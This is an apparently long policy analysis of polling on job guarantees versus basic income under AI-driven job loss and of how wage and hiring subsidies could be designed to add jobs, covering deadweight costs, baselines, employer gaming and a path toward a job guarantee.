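The lead is smaller when the choice is more even. Perrigo (2026), in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, reports on a survey by two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project. They asked people in 60 countries whether they would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income. Just over 1,000 people answered, about 17 per country, which is too few to describe opinion in any single country.

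Cash gets much more support when people don't have to choose between it and jobs. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked American voters about several ways to spend a tax on AI companies, and a clear majority backed each of them, including a basic income. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reported a similar result from a poll by the Heartland Institute and Rasmussen, in which 60 percent of conservatives supported a basic income, although the article calls such proposals troubling. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) found that a guaranteed job is popular too.

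British results for cash are similar. The Greater London Authority's *UBI Polling Report* (2025), a YouGov survey, found that more than twice as many Londoners support a basic income as oppose it. YouGov (2024) found a narrower margin across Britain, 46 percent to 33, which had shrunk by seven points in two years. *Nice idea that people would vote for* (Johnson, Nettle and Johnson, 2026) reports average support of 69 to 75 on a 100-point scale across five British studies. Those studies concentrated on young people and on "red wall" seats, the former Labour strongholds, so they don't represent the whole country. As for work, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 53 percent of the public back government-guaranteed retraining for workers displaced by AI, a much weaker promise than a job.

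| Source | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | 6,594 Americans, March 2026 | On AI job losses, "which approach do you think the government should prioritize?" | Creating jobs 54%, direct income 17%, neither 15%, not sure 14% |
| Perrigo | Over 1,000 people in 60 countries | A world with guaranteed jobs or with guaranteed income | Jobs 52%, income 39%, no preference 9% |
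| Verasight | 1,000 American adults, March 2026 | "Would you support or oppose creating a program like this?", after a description of a job for anyone who wants one and a 5% tax rise on incomes over $200,000 | For 65%, against 23% |
| Data for Progress | American voters, July 2026 | A tax on AI companies to fund each policy | Job creation 74%, expanded unemployment insurance 70%, basic income 59% |
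| The Western Journal | American voters, 2026 | A tax on technology companies to fund a basic income for every American | For 62% |
| GLA | 1,026 Londoners, July 2025 | "In principle, to what extent, if at all, would you support or oppose" a basic income "paid for by general taxes" | For 50%, against 21% |

### How the wording changes the answers

Support depends heavily on who would pay. When a second version of Verasight's question limited the tax to incomes over $1 million, support for the job guarantee rose from 65 to 75 percent. In London, 64 percent of people thought the government couldn't afford a basic income, so many supporters must have liked the idea while doubting it was affordable. In the autumn of 2017, Gallup found that 48 percent of Americans favoured a basic income for workers displaced by AI, but only 46 percent of those supporters, or about 22 percent of the public, would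 pay higher personal taxes for it. Winning support for a broad tax, such as the 20 percent flat rate in the earlier costing example, would be much harder than winning it for a levy on AI companies.

Mentioning AI job loss seems to affect support less than one might expect, though the evidence is poor. A few months before Gallup's poll, Pew Research Center found that 60 percent of Americans would favour a guaranteed income for everyone if machines could do many human jobs. Both questions mentioned automation, yet the answers differ by 12 points, so other details of the wording must matter a lot. A pollster could isolate the effect of mentioning AI by asking two random groups the same question but including AI in only one version.

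The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that American voters would support either a job guarantee or a basic income if AI did widespread harm. But only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues, so few have probably thought hard about the remedies. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, added that people's answers depend on whether they imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000. The Austrian experiment supports her point, since raising the basic income from €1,000 to €2,000 a month increased support for it by 18 points.

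Americans like the idea of earned benefits but oppose compulsory service. More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty* found that seven times as many Americans preferred earning support and training through national service as preferred something like a basic income. More than eight in ten Democrats and Republicans supported voluntary service, but Americans opposed mandatory service. More in Common did the research with the American Service Project, which campaigns for national service, so the seven-to-one ratio should be read with some caution. The finding that Americans oppose mandatory service is more convincing because it went against the campaign's cause.

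An AI dividend, a payment to every citizen from AI's profits, may avoid some of the hostility to unearned cash. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. The most popular answer on ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines, and even more people wanted the profits of AI companies shared with the public. The same respondents preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, so people can evidently want both a share of the machines and a job.

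### Employers who would rather hire than give

Poll answers have no financial consequences, so it helps to see what people choose when money is at stake. *Work Over Just Cash* (Macchi and Stalder, 2023) reports an experiment with 399 employers and 449 workers at small grain-processing firms in Kampala, Uganda. Each employer started with 15,000 shillings, about $4, and had to give some of it to an anonymous worker, either as a gift or as pay for a half-hour task. Workers chose which they would rather receive. Everyone made a series of choices with different wages and gifts, and one choice was carried out for a randomly drawn 5 percent of pairs.

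Employers chose work 86.5 percent of the time, and workers 87.8 percent. When the gift was 3,000 shillings and the wage 500, 57 percent of workers still chose to work. Nearly 80 percent of employers would pay a wage of 10,000 shillings, over three times the going rate, rather than give 3,000. Some of them may have wanted to hand over more money, so the workers' choices are clearer evidence of a preference for work.

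Pairs that drew a deliberately pointless task, loading three sacks onto a truck and unloading them, chose work about as often as the others. A dislike of cash can't explain why they chose work, because most employers preferred giving cash to giving food. Employers also made very similar choices for other pairs, when they had nothing to gain. The most common reason, given for roughly 60 percent of employers' choices and 45 percent of workers', was that people must work to receive money.

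These workers already had full-time jobs, and half an hour of a familiar task was little burden to them. A mill owner choosing how to help one person is also in a different position from a taxpayer choosing a national programme. Still, if givers are content to pay for pointless work, public opinion won't keep a job guarantee from turning into make-work. Pew's 2017 survey also suggests this, as 58 percent of Americans supported paying people for tasks that machines could do faster and more cheaply. Macchi and Stalder (2025), in *Informal Redistribution Through Work*, calculate that such symbolic work makes the Kampala firms less productive, since without it their effective size is 6.4 percent smaller and their revenue per hour 9.3 percent higher.

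### Whether the preference would survive mass job loss

People may prefer jobs to cash because of a norm of reciprocity, the belief that anyone who receives support should give something back, whatever the state of the labour market. Or they may expect work only from people who could find it. In that case, their objection to cash should fade once there are no jobs to find.

If voters prefer jobs to cash because they value reciprocity, they will keep preferring jobs even when half the offices in their town have closed, and they will accept a lot of make-work. If they prefer jobs because jobs are available, support for cash should rise as white-collar work disappears. It should rise first in the places that lose the most jobs, and for recipients nobody could blame for being out of work, such as a 58-year-old accountant whose whole profession has shrunk.

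Some evidence favours availability. In the later version of the Kampala study, employers stopped requiring work when the recipient had a verifiable emergency. In Britain, NatCen reports that opponents of more spending on "welfare benefits for the poor" outnumber supporters by 15 percentage points, but 49 percent want to spend more on disabled people who can't work and 7 percent are against it. People in both countries seem willing to drop the demand for work when they can see that someone has a good reason not to work.

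A lost career may be harder to see that way. In polling for the British government's *Young people and work report*, 60 percent thought a first job was harder to find than it had been for their parents' generation. Yet when asked why more young people were out of work and education, 41 percent picked a lack of motivation and 37 percent picked a lack of apprenticeships and entry-level jobs. As long as nursing homes are hiring, many voters may think the accountant could find work if she tried. Opinion could therefore lag years behind the labour market even if the norm does depend on jobs.

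Ramamurti's evidence for reciprocity is the strongest, because his respondents chose guaranteed jobs even for an imagined world where machines did nearly everything. But they lived in a world with plenty of jobs, and a job guarantee would make work available again in the imagined one. A better test would describe a place with no jobs, public or private, and ask whether people there should have to do anything in return for cash.

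A simpler explanation may also be that people expect a job to pay better. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher whom Perrigo quotes, thinks people are more confident that they can get ahead through work than that an AI economy will give them a good, stable income. If so, a basic income that paid as much as a guaranteed job, and that people trusted to last, would close much of the gap without any change in norms.

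Reciprocity doesn't necessarily rule out cash either. Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner, replied to the Data for Progress poll that everyone deserves a share of AI's gains because everyone's work went into training it. On that argument, people have already contributed. It's unclear whether voters accept this argument, but it would explain why they support a share of AI profits more than a benefit.

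The order in which a government introduces the policies could also matter. If voters expect people to work only when jobs are available, a job guarantee would revive that expectation, because anyone living on a basic income would be turning down a job. A government that wants both policies might therefore find it easier to pass the basic income first, or the two together, than to add a basic income after a job guarantee.

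## Designing a job subsidy that adds jobs

Voters who prefer jobs to cash may be content with jobs at private employers. A job subsidy pays employers to provide such jobs, and a government can start small. But the subsidy adds jobs only if employers hire or keep people they would otherwise have turned away or replaced.

### How a subsidy changes the choice between a worker and an AI system

A firm that could replace a worker with AI compares the cost of each. A subsidy for employing the worker changes that comparison directly, whereas a basic income leaves it unchanged. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of competing firms to work out which policies would affect the firm's decision.

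The firms in the model are identical. People and AI do each task equally well and AI is cheaper, but each further task is harder to automate than the last. Wages are fixed. Workers spend part of their pay on the firms' product, while owners spend nothing on it. Every layoff therefore reduces sales unless the worker finds other income. The firms all decide at the same time how much to automate, and they know exactly how sales will change.

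A firm automates a job if

*w* − *c* − *ℓ* / *N* > *i*

where *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of the AI, *i* is the cost of fitting the AI into that particular job, and *ℓ* is the revenue that all *N* firms together lose from one layoff. Take a $60,000 job and some of the values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use as an illustration. AI costs 30 percent of the wage, or $18,000. A displaced worker loses 70 percent of her income, and half of that would have gone on the firms' product, so each layoff costs the firms $21,000 in sales.

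With seven firms, the one that automates the job bears only $3,000 of the lost sales, and the other six lose $18,000 between them. The firm saves $42,000 on wages, so it goes ahead whenever fitting the AI in costs less than $39,000. If all seven could make a binding agreement, they would automate the job only when fitting the AI in costs less than $21,000. Without an agreement, they automate too many jobs, which reduces their own profits as well as their workers' incomes.

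A basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not it automates, so the threshold stays at $39,000. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, because the firm keeps the same fraction of its profit either way. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce the problem but don't remove it. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test, only a tax on each automated task solves it completely. In this example the right tax is $18,000.

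They don't test a job subsidy, but the same algebra applies. If the government pays the firm $18,000 a year to keep a person in the job, the saving from automation falls to $24,000 and the threshold falls to $21,000, as it would under the tax. But the tax raises money, while the subsidy spends it, partly on jobs that no firm was about to automate.

The $18,000 is only an illustration, and whether firms automate too much or too little depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they find better-paid jobs, each layoff increases demand, firms automate too little, and a subsidy for keeping people in their current jobs makes the problem worse. The result about basic income applies only to a payment that everyone gets. Wage insurance for displaced workers would replace some of their lost spending and so reduce excessive automation.

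A government could also change the taxes that make workers more expensive relative to equipment. American employers pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax, which adds $4,590 to the cost of a $60,000 worker, while the tax code favours investment in equipment. Leicht and Ball would move some of the payroll tax onto investment in AI, keeping total revenue unchanged. Like a subsidy, this would make workers cheaper relative to AI, though in the example it would close only part of the $18,000 gap.

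### What one added job costs

The most useful number for judging a job subsidy is its cost per added job:

cost per added job = subsidy per worker / share of subsidised jobs that are new

If an employer gets $10,000 for each worker and one in five of the subsidized jobs is new, each added job costs $50,000. The other four payments are deadweight, meaning they go to jobs that would have existed anyway. If some of the new jobs displace jobs at other firms, fewer than one in five adds to total employment, and each added job costs more than $50,000.

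To compare jobs of different lengths, *Take a chance on me* (Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) counts years of work, so a job that lasts six months counts as half. It estimates that abolishing British employers' payroll tax for everyone under 25 would cost £132,000 per added year of work, against £37,000 for a grant limited to hiring young people who have spent six months on benefits. Both figures are gross costs, which don't subtract the money the government gets back when a new worker pays tax and stops claiming benefits.

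A subsidy can have enormous deadweight and still look fairly cheap per added job. The US Work Opportunity Tax Credit covered up to 40 percent of first-year wages for hires from disadvantaged groups, mainly people on food stamps. In *Hiring Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*, Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver used records on 13 million people in Wisconsin to estimate that employers would have made 97 percent of the subsidised hires anyway. Nationally, the credit cost about $2 billion a year for 2.5 million hires, or $800 each. If only 3 percent of those hires were additional, each added hire cost about $27,000. But Jain and colleagues can't rule out that the credit added no hires at all, in which case a cost per added hire can't be calculated.

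### Paying for added jobs

In a 1980 article, *The Case for Subsidising Extra Jobs*, the British economists Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell argued that governments should subsidise only the jobs that firms add. A firm deciding whether to expand looks at the cost of the next worker, so a subsidy for added workers encourages about as much hiring as a subsidy for the whole staff would.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and would hire five more if the government paid it $10,000 for each. If the government subsidizes all 105 workers, it spends $1.05 million, or $210,000 per added job. If it subsidizes only the five new workers, each added job costs $10,000. It could double that payment and still save most of what it would spend on subsidizing everyone.

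A short calculation shows why lowering the rate doesn't fix a broad subsidy. Suppose it covers a small fraction *r* of the wage *W* for all *E* workers in some group, and employment rises by *ε* percent for each 1 percent fall in the cost of labour. The government spends *r* × *W* × *E* and gets *ε* × *r* × *E* new jobs, so each one costs

*W* / *ε*

The cost of each added job is *W* / *ε*, whatever the subsidy rate, where *W* is a year's wage and *ε* is the elasticity of employment with respect to wage costs. If *ε* is 1, each added job costs a full year's wage. *Should we pay employers to take people on?* (Evans, 2026) cites the British official forecasters' assumption of 0.4, which raises the cost to two and a half years' wages. If the subsidy covers only a share *m* of workers but encourages hiring just as much, the cost falls to *m* × *W* / *ε*.

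The US New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977 and 1978 worked on much the same principle as Layard and Nickell's proposal. A firm whose employment grew by more than 2 percent over the previous year could claim half of the first $4,200 it paid each additional worker, up to $100,000 per firm. Jeffrey Perloff and Michael Wachter found in 1979 that firms that knew about the credit grew about 3 percent faster than firms that didn't. In 1981 John Bishop estimated that it added between 150,000 and 670,000 jobs in construction and distribution.

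Neither result is very secure. A firm that is already growing has more reason to learn about a credit for growing firms. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2017) also points out that the studies had no proper control group, because the credit covered the whole country at once.

Cahuc and colleagues' own evidence, from France, is much better. In December 2008 the French government announced that firms with fewer than ten employees would pay reduced social contributions, or none, on new low-wage hires until the end of 2009. At the minimum wage, this hiring credit cut the cost of a worker by 12 percent. Nobody had expected it, and eligibility depended on a firm's size before the announcement, so firms couldn't shrink to qualify. Cahuc and colleagues compared firms just below the limit with firms of 10 to 14 employees and found that the credit raised employment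 growth by 0.8 percentage points within a year. Firms didn't cut the hours of existing staff or dismiss more of them.

The subsidy covered about 26 percent of the workers in the firms that used it, and *ε* was about 1, so the formula gives a cost of about a quarter of a year's wage per added job. Cahuc and colleagues found the same cost. Savings on benefits brought the net cost to around zero.

The French credit paid for any eligible hire, even at a firm that was shrinking. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions?*, Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2014) estimated that paying only firms that were growing would have produced about four times as many jobs from the same budget. The estimate assumes that the same share of firms would have claimed the credit, which is optimistic because a firm hiring in January can't be sure how large it will be in December.

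### Where to set the baseline

Paying only for added jobs requires a baseline, the employment level above which the subsidy starts. The New Jobs Tax Credit set it at 102 percent of the previous year's employment. That would be a poor choice if AI were reducing office work everywhere. A firm with 100 junior analysts that expects to need only 70 next year would get nothing for keeping 85, so the subsidy gives it no reason to keep more than 70. The best baseline in the French estimate was a 1 percent fall in employment, which rewards firms for shrinking less than they otherwise would.

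For white-collar work, the government could adjust each firm's baseline by the average national change in employment for the occupation. If junior analyst jobs fell by 30 percent nationally, a firm that started with 100 junior analysts would have a baseline of 70. If it kept 85, it could claim the subsidy for 15. The baseline also shouldn't depend on the firm's own recent hiring, because expanding this year would then make it harder for the firm to qualify next year.

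New companies complicate any baseline, because all their jobs count as added. A law firm could set up a subsidiary, move its trainees there and claim the subsidy for each one. To prevent this, the tax authority would have to treat firms under common ownership as one employer and track workers who move between them.

### Choosing who qualifies

The Paycheck Protection Program shows how expensive it can be to save jobs when a government barely targets its support. In 2020 it made about $525 billion in forgivable loans, mainly to American firms with up to 500 employees, with little check on whether the pandemic had hurt them. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the loans preserved two to three million years of employment, at $169,000 to $258,000 per year of employment, and that only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Congress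 was in a hurry and had no administrative system for identifying which firms needed help, but a government preparing for AI has time to build one.

Narrow targeting can also fail if the person hiring doesn't know who qualifies. Jain and colleagues studied hiring at 170 firms that used the Work Opportunity Tax Credit. Fewer than 20 percent of the firms' job applications collected the information needed to determine eligibility. Many of the firms that did collect it kept it from the managers who made hiring decisions, and hiring professionals said they feared discrimination lawsuits. The credit expired in December 2025, and by March lawmakers from both parties wanted to revive and expand it, according to the Maxwell School's *Does the Work Opportunity Tax Credit Help Workers?* (2026).

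A hiring manager can see an applicant's age much more easily than whether the applicant receives food stamps, but age is a crude guide to who needs help, because many unemployed young people find work quickly without a subsidy. The Youth Futures Foundation, a British charity, reviewed research on wage subsidies for young people and found that, on average, about one in 33 participants got a job because of the subsidy. At $10,000 per participant, each added job would cost $330,000.

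Time without work is probably a better test of eligibility, since someone who has searched for a year is less likely to get a job without help. But firms and workers may wait until the worker qualifies. An employer who could hire an accountant in December, nine months into her search, might wait until March, when she would bring a subsidy.

### How much to pay, and for how long

The rate still determines who a subsidy can reach. A 10 percent subsidy might get a slightly unprofitable junior worker hired, but it does nothing for someone whose work is worth a quarter of her wage. A high enough rate would reach her too, but it would also pay more to every employer who would have hired without the subsidy.

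The French results suggest keeping subsidies short. Cahuc and colleagues used their estimates to simulate other versions of the credit. Here are the costs per added job, as a percentage of a year's wage:

| Version of the credit | Wages don't respond | Wages respond |
|---|---|---|
| One unexpected year, small group of firms | 25% | 25% |
| One unexpected year, all firms | 26% | 26% |
| Permanent, small group of firms | 97% | 97% |
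| Permanent, all firms | 103% | 217% |

A permanent credit costs about four times as much because workers keep replacing one another, and it eventually covers nearly everyone's first year in a job. If all firms can use it, they also compete harder for staff, which raises wages and absorbs much of the subsidy. Wages would rise less if AI left many people looking for work. A government can surprise employers with a credit only once, and promising one in every recession is also expensive.

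Sweden's experience supports longer subsidies. Sweden began cutting payroll tax for young workers in 2007. By 2009 the rate for those aged 26 or under was 15.49 percent instead of 31.42 percent, which made them 12 percent cheaper to employ. Their take-home pay didn't rise relative to slightly older workers' pay, so employers kept the whole saving. A new government thought the cut produced too few jobs for its cost and repealed it in 2015 and 2016.

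*Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019, revised 2021) found that the effect grew for years and outlasted the subsidy. The study compared young workers with people aged 35 to 40, who had never qualified. The subsidy raised young people's employment rate by 2.3 percentage points in 2010 to 2013, by 4.4 points in 2014 and 2015, and by 6.3 points in the three years after its repeal. People who had aged out of the subsidy were also more likely to work.

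Youth employment rises more than other employment in a recovery, so some of this would have happened anyway. After adjusting for the business cycle, Saez and colleagues estimate an effect of 3 to 3.5 points in the last years of the tax cut and more than 3 points afterwards. The adjustment relies on patterns from 1993 to 2006, so these estimates may be too high. Even if the effect was smaller, it is striking that the jobs didn't disappear when the tax cut ended and young workers became 14 percent more expensive.

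Employers may have learned that young people were better workers than they had assumed. The share of job adverts with a minimum age fell during the tax cut and didn't recover afterwards. *Female-Targeted Hiring Subsidies, Firm Learning, and Women's Employment* (Distefano, Incoronato and Raute, 2026) found something similar in Italy, where firms that used a temporary payroll tax cut to hire women who had been out of work continued to hire more women with career breaks.

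A subsidy is much cheaper if its effects last, because jobs remain after the government stops paying for them. Saez and colleagues calculate that these lasting effects more than double the employment gain. Even so, IFAU, Sweden's official labour market evaluator, concludes from the wider research in its submission *Tillfälligt nedsatta arbetsgivaravgifter för 19–23-åringar* (2025) that the cuts had real effects but produced "expensive jobs". IFAU opposed a new temporary cut, but parliament passed one. According to the Riksdag's *Temporarily reduced employers' contributions for young people*, it runs from April 2026 to September 2027 and covers pay up to 25,000 kronor a month.

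Whether the Swedish pattern would recur in an AI transition depends on what employers learn while the subsidy lasts. If firms have stopped hiring juniors out of caution, a few years of subsidy could show them that juniors are still useful. But if AI is doing more of the juniors' work every year, firms will learn that they need fewer juniors, and the jobs will disappear when the subsidy ends.

### Tax relief or cash

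A tax deduction does little for a start-up that hasn't made a profit, because the start-up has no tax to reduce. Nonprofits and public agencies get nothing either, although they may have plenty of useful work. Refundable credits and cash grants both pay out even when the employer owes no tax, but with grants someone has to process the claims.

When the money arrives and who sees it also matter. Sweden built its tax cut into the payroll software, so nearly every eligible employer received it automatically. French employers filled in a one-page form for each hire and got their money back every quarter. Under the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, the benefit reached the firm's tax department long after a manager had chosen whom to hire. A subsidy that lowers the payroll bill in the month of hiring gives that manager a better reason to consider it.

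### The junior job subsidy

Leicht and Ball suggest making 50 percent of the wage "tax-deductible" for the employer in the first year when a worker starts a first job or enters a new industry. The share would fall by ten percentage points each year and reach zero after five years. The government could limit the subsidy to particular industries, occupations or job levels, using criteria set by federal statistical agencies. The whole programme would expire after perhaps a decade.

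The wording leaves the size of the subsidy unclear, because American firms can already deduct all of the wages they pay. Read literally, making half of a wage deductible gives them nothing new. Leicht and Ball might mean an extra deduction on top of the ordinary one. Or they might mean a credit, which reduces the tax bill itself. For a profitable firm that pays a new hire $60,000 and faces the 21 percent corporate tax, these are worth very different amounts:

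| Year | Share of wage | Value as an extra deduction | Value as a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $6,300 | $30,000 |
| 2 | 40% | $5,040 | $24,000 |
| 3 | 30% | $3,780 | $18,000 |
| 4 | 20% | $2,520 | $12,000 |
| 5 | 10% | $1,260 | $6,000 |
| Total | | $18,900 | $90,000 |

If a firm had to subtract the credit from the wages it deducts, as the New Jobs Tax Credit required, the total would fall to $71,100.

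After the ordinary tax deduction, a $60,000 salary costs the firm $47,400. The extra deduction would cut that cost by about 13 percent in the first year, close to the French and Swedish cuts, which added jobs, but the saving would shrink quickly after that. A credit would cut the first-year cost by more than 60 percent. Leicht and Ball write that they want to keep junior jobs "by brute force for a while" and that no current budget could handle even narrow job subsidies, which suggests they have in mind a subsidy much closer in size to the credit.

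If two million people a year qualified at this salary and all stayed for five years, the programme would eventually cost about $38 billion a year as a deduction or $180 billion as a credit. By comparison, the proposed SKILL Act has a budget of $500 million a year. It would give employers $2,500 for each person who completes training they support and another $2,500 for each graduate they hire, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). That budget would cover 100,000 trainees a year if employers hired them all.

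Leicht and Ball's subsidy has no baseline, so it would pay for every eligible hire. Even if it closed the 19 percent gap in young workers' employment in the more AI-exposed occupations, firms would collect it for 81 jobs that already exist for every 19 it added. Because only about one subsidized job in five would be new, each added year of work would cost about $95,000. Paying only for jobs above a baseline of 81 would cut that to $18,000, the average yearly credit. Adding a baseline is the most valuable change a government could make to the proposal, if the statistics are good enough to set one.

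The falling rate also depends on a junior's work becoming more valuable. With the credit, a firm breaks even in the first year if her work is worth $30,000, but it needs $36,000 in the second year and $60,000 in the sixth, even if she never gets a raise. A trainee lawyer might have doubled the value of her work in five years in the past. If AI takes over the next tasks she would have learned, her work could still be worth only $30,000 in the second year, and the firm would start losing money on her.

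It is also unclear whether older career changers would qualify. Leicht and Ball first refer to "a young person's wage", but then include anyone "entering a new industry", which could cover a 45-year-old accountant who moves into hospital administration. She may need the subsidy more than a new graduate does. But industry codes classify employers rather than the work people do, so an accountant who moves from a bank to a hospital changes industry while doing much the same job.

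Leicht and Ball's best argument is that firms may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, then discover years later that they still need people who understand the work. By then, a generation would have missed its training. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since a trainee can leave for a competitor. The Swedish and Italian results make it more plausible that a subsidy could help. But Leicht and Ball concede that firms may not want human oversight in the long run, in which case they think the subsidy would probably be neither desirable nor effective. They also see it as a possible step towards a job guarantee.

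### How employers could exploit it

Leicht and Ball warn that without much better data, employers could game the subsidy on a large scale. A firm that employs a senior analyst for $140,000 could legally replace her with two juniors who use AI and cost $30,000 each after the first-year credit. Employment would rise by one, and the programme would look like a success unless someone counted the loss of the senior job.

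| What goes wrong | How it happens | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled jobs | A firm moves existing staff to an affiliate in another industry or calls an old job an entry-level one | Payroll records that follow each worker between related firms, with occupation, duties and previous pay |
| Senior staff replaced | Subsidised juniors take over work from people who cost more | Departures, hours and total pay by age and length of service, compared with similar firms outside the programme |
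| Dismissal when the payment ends | A firm replaces a junior with a new one who brings a higher subsidy | Departures by month since hiring, with a jump around each yearly cut |
| Inflated salaries | The firm pays more on paper because the government covers a percentage | Starting pay for eligible and ineligible hires in the same job |

The evidence on dismissals is fairly reassuring. Jain and colleagues found no jump in departures when the Work Opportunity Tax Credit ran out. But few managers seem to have known which workers brought the credit. They would pay more attention to a subsidy that pays $30,000 for a new hire and only $6,000 for a worker in her fifth year.

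Some rules can help. French firms couldn't claim the subsidy for a job if they had dismissed someone from it for economic reasons in the previous six months. A German scheme made employers repay part of the subsidy if they dismissed the worker too soon. Cominetti and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 to 30 percent deadweight for that scheme, which is very low for a hiring subsidy, though a strict repayment rule might also discourage firms from hiring people they are unsure about. Capping the salary that counts towards the subsidy would limit the gain from inflating salaries.

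The data are a harder problem in the United States. Employers report each worker's earnings to their state every quarter, but most states don't collect hours or occupation. Officials could see that a 24-year-old had joined a firm and a 50-year-old had left, but not whether one had taken over the other's work. Congress would have to add both to these reports before the subsidy started, so that officials had a record of what firms did without it.

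It could also introduce the programme in some occupations a year before others, choosing at random among those that meet the criteria, so that researchers could compare junior hiring, senior departures and pay in the two groups. The French study was able to make a similar comparison because the government had excluded firms with ten or more employees to save money.

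## Turning the subsidy into a guarantee

Leicht and Ball hope that a few years of subsidy will give firms time to find new uses for junior workers. If AI instead replaces people permanently, they think the subsidy could become a "gateway" to larger redistribution measures "centered around purposeful human work". By then, voters and officials would be used to the government paying for jobs, so a job guarantee would be a smaller change.

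But Leicht and Ball also list "jobs guarantees" among the most damaging things a government could do now, alongside bans on automation and compulsory reviews before layoffs. Because nobody knows yet what people will do in an AI economy, Leicht and Ball want firms to be free to close old divisions and try new ones until somebody finds out. They point to Europe, where dismissing workers costs far more than in the United States, and to research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others linking strict job protection to less innovation and fewer new firms.

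They reconcile the two positions by timing. While people might still find new roles, a guarantee could slow their search by keeping them where they are. There is little search to slow if no new roles exist. They write that job guarantees "would stymie creative destruction if we went there too early".

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the European evidence is about the cost of firing people. Under a job guarantee like Tcherneva's, firms remain free to dismiss workers, and may find this easier if those workers can take a public job. A guarantee could still slow change, because a new firm that can't match a public job at $25 an hour will struggle to hire.

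Knowing when to switch is the harder problem. Leicht and Ball accept that the start of a lasting collapse would look much like an ordinary industrial revolution. Leicht had already called this a timing problem for policy in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in July 2025. A subsidy that works makes the timing harder to judge, because it keeps juniors on the payroll and employment figures look healthy while the value of their work falls. Politicians may not wait for good evidence anyway. In the interview behind ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht discusses why even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics.

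### How large the subsidy would have to be

The subsidy needed to keep someone in a $60,000 job is again her wage minus the value of her work, but here that value is net of the cost of supervising her. If she produces $7,000 worth of work and a manager spends $12,000 worth of time checking it, the firm is $5,000 worse off before it pays her anything.

| Value of a year's work | Subsidy needed | Share of the wage | What the employer puts in |
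|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $15,000 | 25% | $45,000 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | 67% | $20,000 |
| Nothing | $60,000 | 100% | Nothing |
| −$5,000 | $65,000 | 108% | Nothing, and it receives $5,000 towards supervision |

When the subsidy covers 25 percent of the wage, the job is still an ordinary one with some public help. At 100 percent, the government pays for all the labour, and the employer becomes a contractor that supplies the tasks, a desk and a manager. A nonprofit that runs a project under a job guarantee does much the same thing, except that a public body has agreed that the project is worth doing. Paying more than the full wage is normal under a guarantee too, since a guaranteed job costs one and a half times the wage by Tcherneva's ratios.

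A tax deduction can't realistically go this far. A profitable firm that keeps a worker whose output is worth nothing loses $47,400 after the ordinary deduction for her salary. At a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the firm would need an extra deduction of about $226,000, nearly four times her wage, to make up that loss. So a government that wanted to be able to raise the subsidy that far would have to pay it in cash or as a refundable credit.

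It would also pay many firms too much, because officials can't see what each worker's output is worth. Suppose the output of four workers has the four values in the table. Keeping them all employed costs $180,000 if each firm gets exactly the subsidy it needs, but $260,000 if every firm gets the 108 percent rate. The government could ask firms to bid and accept those that would employ someone for the smallest subsidy. But an auction for each worker is closer to buying services from contractors than to giving a tax break.

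### What a higher rate leaves out

Even a subsidy of 108 percent isn't a job guarantee. A person can't demand a job, nobody has to employ the people firms turn down, and the public has no say over the tasks. There is no set wage, and the programme expires. Congress could add the missing features one at a time.

The easiest change is to give the claim to the subsidy to the worker instead of the employer. Congress could give every eligible person a certificate to take to any employer, who would receive the subsidy for as long as she stayed. If she left a bad boss, she could take the certificate to another employer. Her eligibility would depend on her own record, such as six months without work, and not on how the firm describes the job.

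Paying the subsidy to the worker would also give her the claim to it. EIG, an American think tank, favours this approach for low-wage workers. But firms still wouldn't hire her if her work were worth less than the minimum wage, so a certificate that pays the employer can reach more people. If Congress stopped at the certificate, people with useful skills would find jobs, but many others would have a certificate that no firm wanted.

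Those people need an employer that has to hire them. Congress would have to name a public body and require it to offer a job, within perhaps eight weeks, to anyone whose certificate no firm has accepted. That body would need premises, projects and supervisors. At one supervisor for every 15 workers, five million participants would require about 333,000 supervisors. Tcherneva argues that after decades of austerity, the government must first rebuild the public sector, giving it enough staff and money to provide services such as childcare and elder care.

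This is a large gap in the gateway claim. Officials who run a subsidy learn to check payroll records and catch fraud, which a guarantee would also need, but they never have to find anyone a task or deal with someone who doesn't turn up. After ten years, the government could have a tax office that runs the subsidy very well and still not know how to be an employer. Stopping after this second change would at least give everyone a job. However, firms would choose first, and the public employer would get the people they had turned down, so its jobs might carry a stigma.

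By then the government could be paying a junior analyst's entire salary at a bank while the school across the road has no counsellor. To get a say over the work, the government could replace the tax credit with a contract whenever the subsidy exceeds, for example, 80 percent of the wage. The employer would have to list the worker's tasks, and a local board could refuse those that benefit nobody outside the firm. This would prevent some waste, but it would also slow hiring. Small firms might not bother to apply, and the board could favour its friends.

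If Congress stopped at that point, pay would still depend on what the employer had agreed to. One person could get $120,000 in public money and another $35,000, even if AI had made both jobs worthless. A wage rule would cap the subsidy at a single hourly rate, such as $25, or $52,000 a year. Employers could pay more, but few would for work that is worth nothing to them, so many displaced professionals would take a pay cut.

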